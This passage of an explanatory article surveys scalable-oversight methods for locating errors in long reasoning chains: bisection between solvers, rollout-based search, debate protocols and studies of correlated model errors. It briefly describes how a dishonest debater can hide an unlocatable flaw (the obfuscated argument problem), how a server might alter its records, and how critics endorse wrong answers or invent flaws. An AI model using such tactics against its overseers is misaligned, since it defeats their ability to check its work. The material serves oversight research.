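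Moderate mistakes in the probabilities do little harm if the overseer can keep going until the error turns up. Doubling every probability doesn't change the order of the checks. If the true chances were 60% for cooking and 15% for touching, the order in the table would take 22 minutes on average, compared with 19 for the best order. With a fixed budget, a mistake can be much worse, because the overseer may never check a step that seems unlikely to be wrong. Someone who had read in Scientific American that the black plastic intake estimate was correct would have had little reason to check it. Spending part of the budget on steps chosen at random gives every step some chance of being checked.

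The black plastic calculation also violated the assumption that there is only one error. An overseer who finds a mistake should correct it, reassess which steps could change the decision, and keep checking while the budget lasts. All of this requires some basis for ranking the steps, and an overseer without one needs a search method that works without a ranking.

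## Finding the error with few checks

An overseer who can't rank the steps can check some of them at random. In a chain of 64 steps with one error, eight random checks have an 8/64, or 12.5%, chance of finding it, wherever it is. Checking every step in order until the error turns up takes 32.5 checks on average. Checking steps in order of likely loss works better, but it requires estimates that the overseer may not have. The search can be much faster if the overseer also has a second solver's record of the same calculation, an answer key, or a critic who points to a suspicious step.

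### Bisection between two solvers

Suppose two solvers have worked through the same 64 steps and recorded every intermediate result, and their final answers differ. The overseer compares their results after step 32. If the results agree, the overseer searches the second half, and if not, the first half. *Bisection* repeats this, testing the midpoint and keeping the half that must contain a fault, until one step is left. If one solver makes a single error, at step 41, the search runs like this:

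| Results compared after step | Do they agree? | Steps left to search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Yes | 33–64 |
| 48 | No | 33–48 |
| 40 | Yes | 41–48 |
| 44 | No | 41–44 |
| 42 | No | 41–42 |
| 41 | No | 41 |

Six comparisons are always enough, because 64 is 2⁶. The overseer then checks step 41 to learn which solver got it wrong.

To prove that this works, let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be what the two solvers have recorded after step $i$, and let $L$ and $R$ be the left and right ends of the stretch still under search. At every stage,

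$$a_L = b_L \quad\text{and}\quad a_R \neq b_R.$$

Throughout the search, the solvers' records agree at step $L$ and differ at step $R$. This is true at the start, when $L = 0$ and $R = 64$, because the solvers begin with the same problem and end with different answers. It stays true because the overseer compares the records at the midpoint $M$, then moves $L$ to $M$ if they agree there and $R$ to $M$ if they don't. When $R = L + 1$, both solvers have carried out step $R$ from identical results and reached different ones. If the step has only one right result, at least one solver made a mistake there.

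The proof still holds if the solvers diverge more than once. Suppose they disagree after steps 10 to 35, agree after steps 36 to 49, and disagree from step 50 on. Because they disagree after step 32, the search moves to the earlier steps and ends at step 10. Step 10 is a real error, but the solver repaired it by step 36, and the final disagreement comes from step 50. The overseer has to correct step 10, redo whatever depends on it, and bisect again if the answers still differ.

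Each comparison must cover everything that later steps may use. Suppose that in the black plastic calculation one solver uses the published intake of 34,700 ng, the other uses the corrected 7,900 ng, and both correctly calculate the limit as 420,000 ng. An overseer who compared only the latest line would find agreement after step 4 and disagreement after step 5 (8.3% against 1.9%), and would blame a division that both solvers did correctly. Comparing the full records would show that the solvers first disagreed at step 1.

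### Refereed delegation

The method comes from cloud computing, where a customer with a weak computer pays others to run a large program. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011), the customer gives the same program to several servers and referees any dispute. The customer gets the right answer as long as one server is honest, even if the others work together. The number of rounds in a dispute grows only with the logarithm of the program's length. Their prototype, Quin, handled ordinary Windows programs. Their *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) gives a fuller account.

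*VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014) describes the search and adapts it to large public logs such as Bitcoin's. At each midpoint, both servers must commit to the state of their computation, typically by sending a short fingerprint of it. This stops a dishonest server from changing its record once it sees where the search is heading. Searching a record of 30 million entries, about the number of Bitcoin transactions in the paper's test, would take 25 comparisons.

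*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies refereed delegation to training and running neural networks. One obstacle was that two computers can run the same program correctly and get different results. Computers round the results of additions, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different chips add in different orders. A search for the first difference would stop at one of these harmless discrepancies. The researchers wrote software that makes every chip add in the same order, which increased the running time of a small Llama model by around 60%.

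Written reasoning varies much more than this. Two sound chains may round differently, or they may order the steps differently or use different methods, so that step 32 in one has no match in the other. Someone has to decide whether two results mean the same thing, and one wrong decision sends the search into the wrong half. If each comparison is right 95% of the time, all six are right only 74% of the time.

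Keeping the records can also take a lot of storage. In the scheme of Arun and colleagues, servers save only occasional checkpoints and rerun the disputed stretch to get finer ones. With 20 checkpoints per round, they rerun less than 6% of the original training, but storing those checkpoints for a model with 8 billion parameters takes a few hundred gigabytes. With so few checkpoints, the servers send every fingerprint at once instead of bisecting, and the referee looks for the first mismatch. An overseer with two lists of 64 numbers can do the same with a short program. Bisection saves effort when each comparison is slow, for instance when a person has to read two passages of prose.

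### Bisection with an answer key

Developers who train process reward models want to know where the first error is in each training solution. They usually have an answer key but no second record. Labelling every step with rollouts takes many completions, so Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, bisect instead. Their method, OmegaPRM, searches a solution with a wrong answer as follows:

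1. Cut the solution at its midpoint and have a model complete the first half eight times.
2. If at least one completion reaches the right answer, assume that the first half is sound and search the second half.
3. If none does, search the first half.
4. Repeat until the remaining piece is short enough to count as one step.

For 64 steps, bisection takes six tests of eight rollouts each, or 48 rollouts, compared with 512 for testing every step. Luo and colleagues report a larger gain, with the same amount of computation producing 15 million labels instead of 200,000, or 75 times as many. Bisection can't account for most of that, because they aimed to divide each solution into 16 pieces, which reduces the number of tests only from 16 to four. Their method also stores its rollouts and searches the unsuccessful ones for further errors.

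A reward model trained on a tenth of these labels helped Gemini Pro solve 69.4% of 500 competition problems, compared with 67.6% for a reward model trained on the human labels in PRM800K and 67.2% for a plain majority vote over 64 attempts. The abstract compares the 69.4% with the 51% that Gemini Pro solved in single attempts.

Throughout this search too, some rollout has succeeded from the left end and none has from the right end, so the search ends at a step after which the model stopped reaching the answer. That step is the first error only if the model never recovers from an error and always succeeds at least once in eight tries from a correct beginning. Luo and colleagues state this assumption as "no false positives or negatives". To reduce such mistakes, they left out questions that were very easy or very hard for the model.

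Recovery is especially damaging because one misleading success makes the search discard the half that contains the error. Take a 64-step solution whose first error is at step 20. The search tests the solution after steps 32, 16, 24, 20, 18 and 19, and the error is already present at three of those points (32, 24 and 20). The search can end at step 20 only if all 24 rollouts from these three points fail. If each rollout has a 10% chance of recovering, they all fail only 8% of the time. Even with a 1% chance, they all fail only 79% of the time. More capable models recover more often, so they make the search miss the error more often.

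### Letting a critic point to the step

Most arguments in words have neither an answer key nor a second record with matching steps. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. The judge only has to settle the point on which the models end up disagreeing, rather than solve the problem.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) work out how little the judge needs to check. In one protocol, a form of bisection, debater A gives the state of the computation at its midpoint, debater B chooses which half to dispute, and they repeat this on the chosen half until the judge can check a single step. In another, A writes out the whole computation, B names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. B wins if the step is wrong, and A wins otherwise.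 The number of human judgements stays the same however long the computation is. For a computation of $T$ steps, an honest debater must do work proportional to about $T \log T$, and can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the judge's reading exactly for computations built from simple logic gates. With $s$ gates, the judge has to read at most

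$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. For 64 gates that is nine: six for the number of the gate B has named, one for the output A claims for it and two for its inputs. A step in a real calculation takes more than three bits to check, but the judge still has to check only one.

These results assume that each step has a definite answer, as 7,000 × 60 does. But people will differ on whether it is reasonable to assume a 60 kg adult. In the 2023 paper's example, a model reviews studies of caffeine and learning and leaves one out because of a flaw. It estimates that three quarters of human raters would agree with this decision. If B objects, raters look at that study, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

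Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument, so the theorem for uncertain judgements assumes that if no single judgement's probability shifts by more than δ, the probability of the final conclusion shifts by less than *K*δ, for some number *K*. The judge then needs a number of ratings proportional to *K*². This saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 8 for a 64-step chain. If every step in that chain has to be right, *K* can be as high as 64. With the constants in the published protocol, even *K* = 1 requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, so "a constant number of judgements" need not be a small number. Those constants are convenient for the proof and surely not the best possible.

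Two other assumptions that matter in practice are that both debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that A writes out an argument a person could have checked by reading all of it.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Debate becomes much harder if the models state only parts of an argument and expand them on request. A dishonest debater can give an argument that must contain a flaw, but neither side can find it. Barnes and Christiano described this as the *obfuscated argument problem* in 2020, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues also discuss it.

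The standard example uses a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that each range contains no factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but identifying which one would amount to factoring the number, and no known method can do that efficiently. The opponent can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest critic of a sound argument could also do.

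The problem also came up in debates between people about physics questions, where dishonest debaters could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. If one of 64 claims is false and the critic can only guess which, the judge who checks the critic's choice will find a true claim 98% of the time, which is no better than checking a claim at random.

An overseer can find the error more easily when the calculation is fully written out, because a capable critic can go through every line before choosing one. The difficulty remains for any line that summarises work the chain doesn't show, such as "a numerical search found no other solution".

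### Estimating instead of pointing

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's task. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into a few subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that each subclaim is true, rather than having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues within that subclaim. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities. Alice gains only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and gains more when the error is larger.

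Suppose Alice divides a flawed 64-step argument into eight groups of eight, and neither she nor Bob knows where the flaw is. Bob gives each group a 1/8 chance of containing it. Alice will probably pick a sound group, and Bob's estimate for that group is off by only 1/8. After another round, the error is about 1/64. Alice therefore gains little from a flaw she can't locate. In ordinary debate, Bob would have to name the flawed group and would usually lose.

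Honest provers pay for this protection, because Bob can also give low probabilities to the subclaims of a sound argument. The guarantee for an honest Alice requires her argument to be *ρ-stable*. Let $z_i$ be the true answer to subclaim $i$ and $z'_i$ a possibly mistaken one. The argument is ρ-stable if, for any ε and any pattern of mistakes,

$$\Pr[z'_i \neq z_i] \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

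The paper's example is a review of whether most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would require mistakes in a quarter of the favourable studies. In the worst case, the majority is certain to be overturned when each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of a mistake, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

A calculation in which every step must be right is less stable. Suppose exactly one of its $q$ subclaims is always wrong, and each has a 1/$q$ chance of being that one. The conclusion then always fails, so ρ equals $q$. But the protocol takes less work than checking the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than $q$, so it helps least with a calculation like the black plastic one, in which a single slip changes the conclusion. Using many subclaims is also impractical, because the bound on Bob's work grows with $q \cdot 2^{3q}$. Going from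 two subclaims to eight multiplies that factor by about a million.

If Alice's argument is true but unstable, she loses on average. The overseer is protected from false conclusions at the price of rejecting some true ones. (The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which came from the way it defined stability. Three of the present authors found and corrected it.)

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, drop the second debater because they doubt that two models will be equally able or that one of them will be truthful. Instead, a single model proves its work to a verifier, who spot-checks the judgements behind that work. This too works when a small share of wrong judgements would not change the conclusion. For example, if it took at least eight wrong steps out of 64 to change a conclusion, and eight steps were wrong, eight random checks would find at least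 one of them 68% of the time, and 24 checks would do so 98% of the time. If the conclusion depends on every judgement, a verifier in general has to check them all, unless the answers follow a simple mathematical pattern.

### What happens when models debate

These theorems don't show that real judges use a critic well. In earlier experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. An overseer with a written calculation can see everything, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested that situation.

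A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. A second copy of it acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The researchers compared this with *consultancy*, in which there is no critic. They scored the judges on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. They also reviewed transcripts to check how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked anything out for themselves.

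| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

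Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge has to check what the critic says. In the last two pairings, the critics were no better than the judges, and the judges often just summarised the critic's view. Since both conditions failed together, and there were only five pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more.

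Critics here endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented flaws, especially on the puzzles. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Letting critics agree may have helped, since a critic that must always object has to invent a flaw when the answer is right. Yeadon and colleagues' judges, who had been told to trust a wrong answer, often found fault with sound steps.

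A flaw the critic invents does a lot of harm unless the judge checks the named step and finds it sound. As judge, the smaller gpt-oss model seems to have tended to accept the critic's claims without checking them.

Further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. In the pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. One independent critique may therefore be enough for an overseer. But the judges ruled on the whole answer, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a critic correctly identifies the wrong step in a long calculation.

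*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a protocol that is closer to bisection. Two models with different answers look for the premise, inference or subquestion behind their disagreement, and either may change its position. Like bisection, the protocol starts from a disagreement, so it can't begin if both models give the same wrong answer.

### When both solvers make the same error

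If two solvers both misread the cooking formula and get 34,700 ng, their records agree at step 1. If only one of them then drops a zero at step 4, bisection finds that error. Once the overseer corrects it, both answers are 8.3%, and the search ends without finding the misread formula.

Several research groups have measured how often models share errors, mostly with multiple-choice questions. If two models each picked at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. On one leaderboard, models that were both wrong agreed about 60% of the time, according to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which takes the figure from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). The 2025 paper also found more shared errors between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

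Other results point the same way:

- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found 15 hard science questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. They chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance, and each model usually repeated its answer when asked again.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.
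- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts of 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while errors by different human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

Multiple-choice figures probably overstate how often two models would make the same error in a calculation, because a wrong number can take far more than three values. Some wrong options also attract almost anyone, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares each match with how often models in general choose that answer. Misreading a formula is like choosing one of these attractive options, whereas dropping a zero is more like a random slip. None of these studies measures how often two long calculations go wrong at the same step.

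Suppose the second solver also fails on half of the calculations that the first gets wrong, and that the two wrong answers match in 60% of those cases. The answers would then agree in 30% of the first solver's faulty calculations. The overseer would never start to bisect those calculations, so keeping more detailed records wouldn't help.

Checking with a different model helps somewhat. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, with the source of each answer hidden. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. *When Does a Second Model Help?* found that when two reviewers looked for defects in the same work, 52% of their findings overlapped if they were the same model and 37% to 46% if they were different models. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026),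 which covers 15 models, reports that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors only from 0.36 to 0.26 and did not shrink the set of cases that both got wrong.

An overseer can also make the solvers less alike by giving them different sources for the inputs, or by having one start from the original formula instead of the published intake. Checking a few steps where the solvers agree gives some protection against shared errors. With eight such checks in a 64-step chain, the chance of finding one shared error is the same 12.5% as before.

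The table compares the methods on a 64-step chain.

| Method | Checks needed | What the overseer needs on record | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checking | 8 steps for a 12.5% chance of finding a single error | The chain | A conclusion that one wrong step can change |
| Bisection between two solvers | 6 comparisons and 1 step | Both solvers' full results after every step, in matching steps | Both solvers making the same error; harmless differences that look like errors |
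| Bisection with rollouts | 48 rollouts | The chain and the right answer | A model that recovers from the error, or fails from a sound beginning |
| Debate over a written argument | 1 step, or many ratings of it if people's judgements vary | Every step of the argument | A critic that shares the error or can't find it; a judge that believes an invented flaw |
| Prover-estimator debate | Human judgement only in the last round, but many calls to the models | A division into a few subclaims at each level | A sound argument that depends on every subclaim, which the prover will usually lose |
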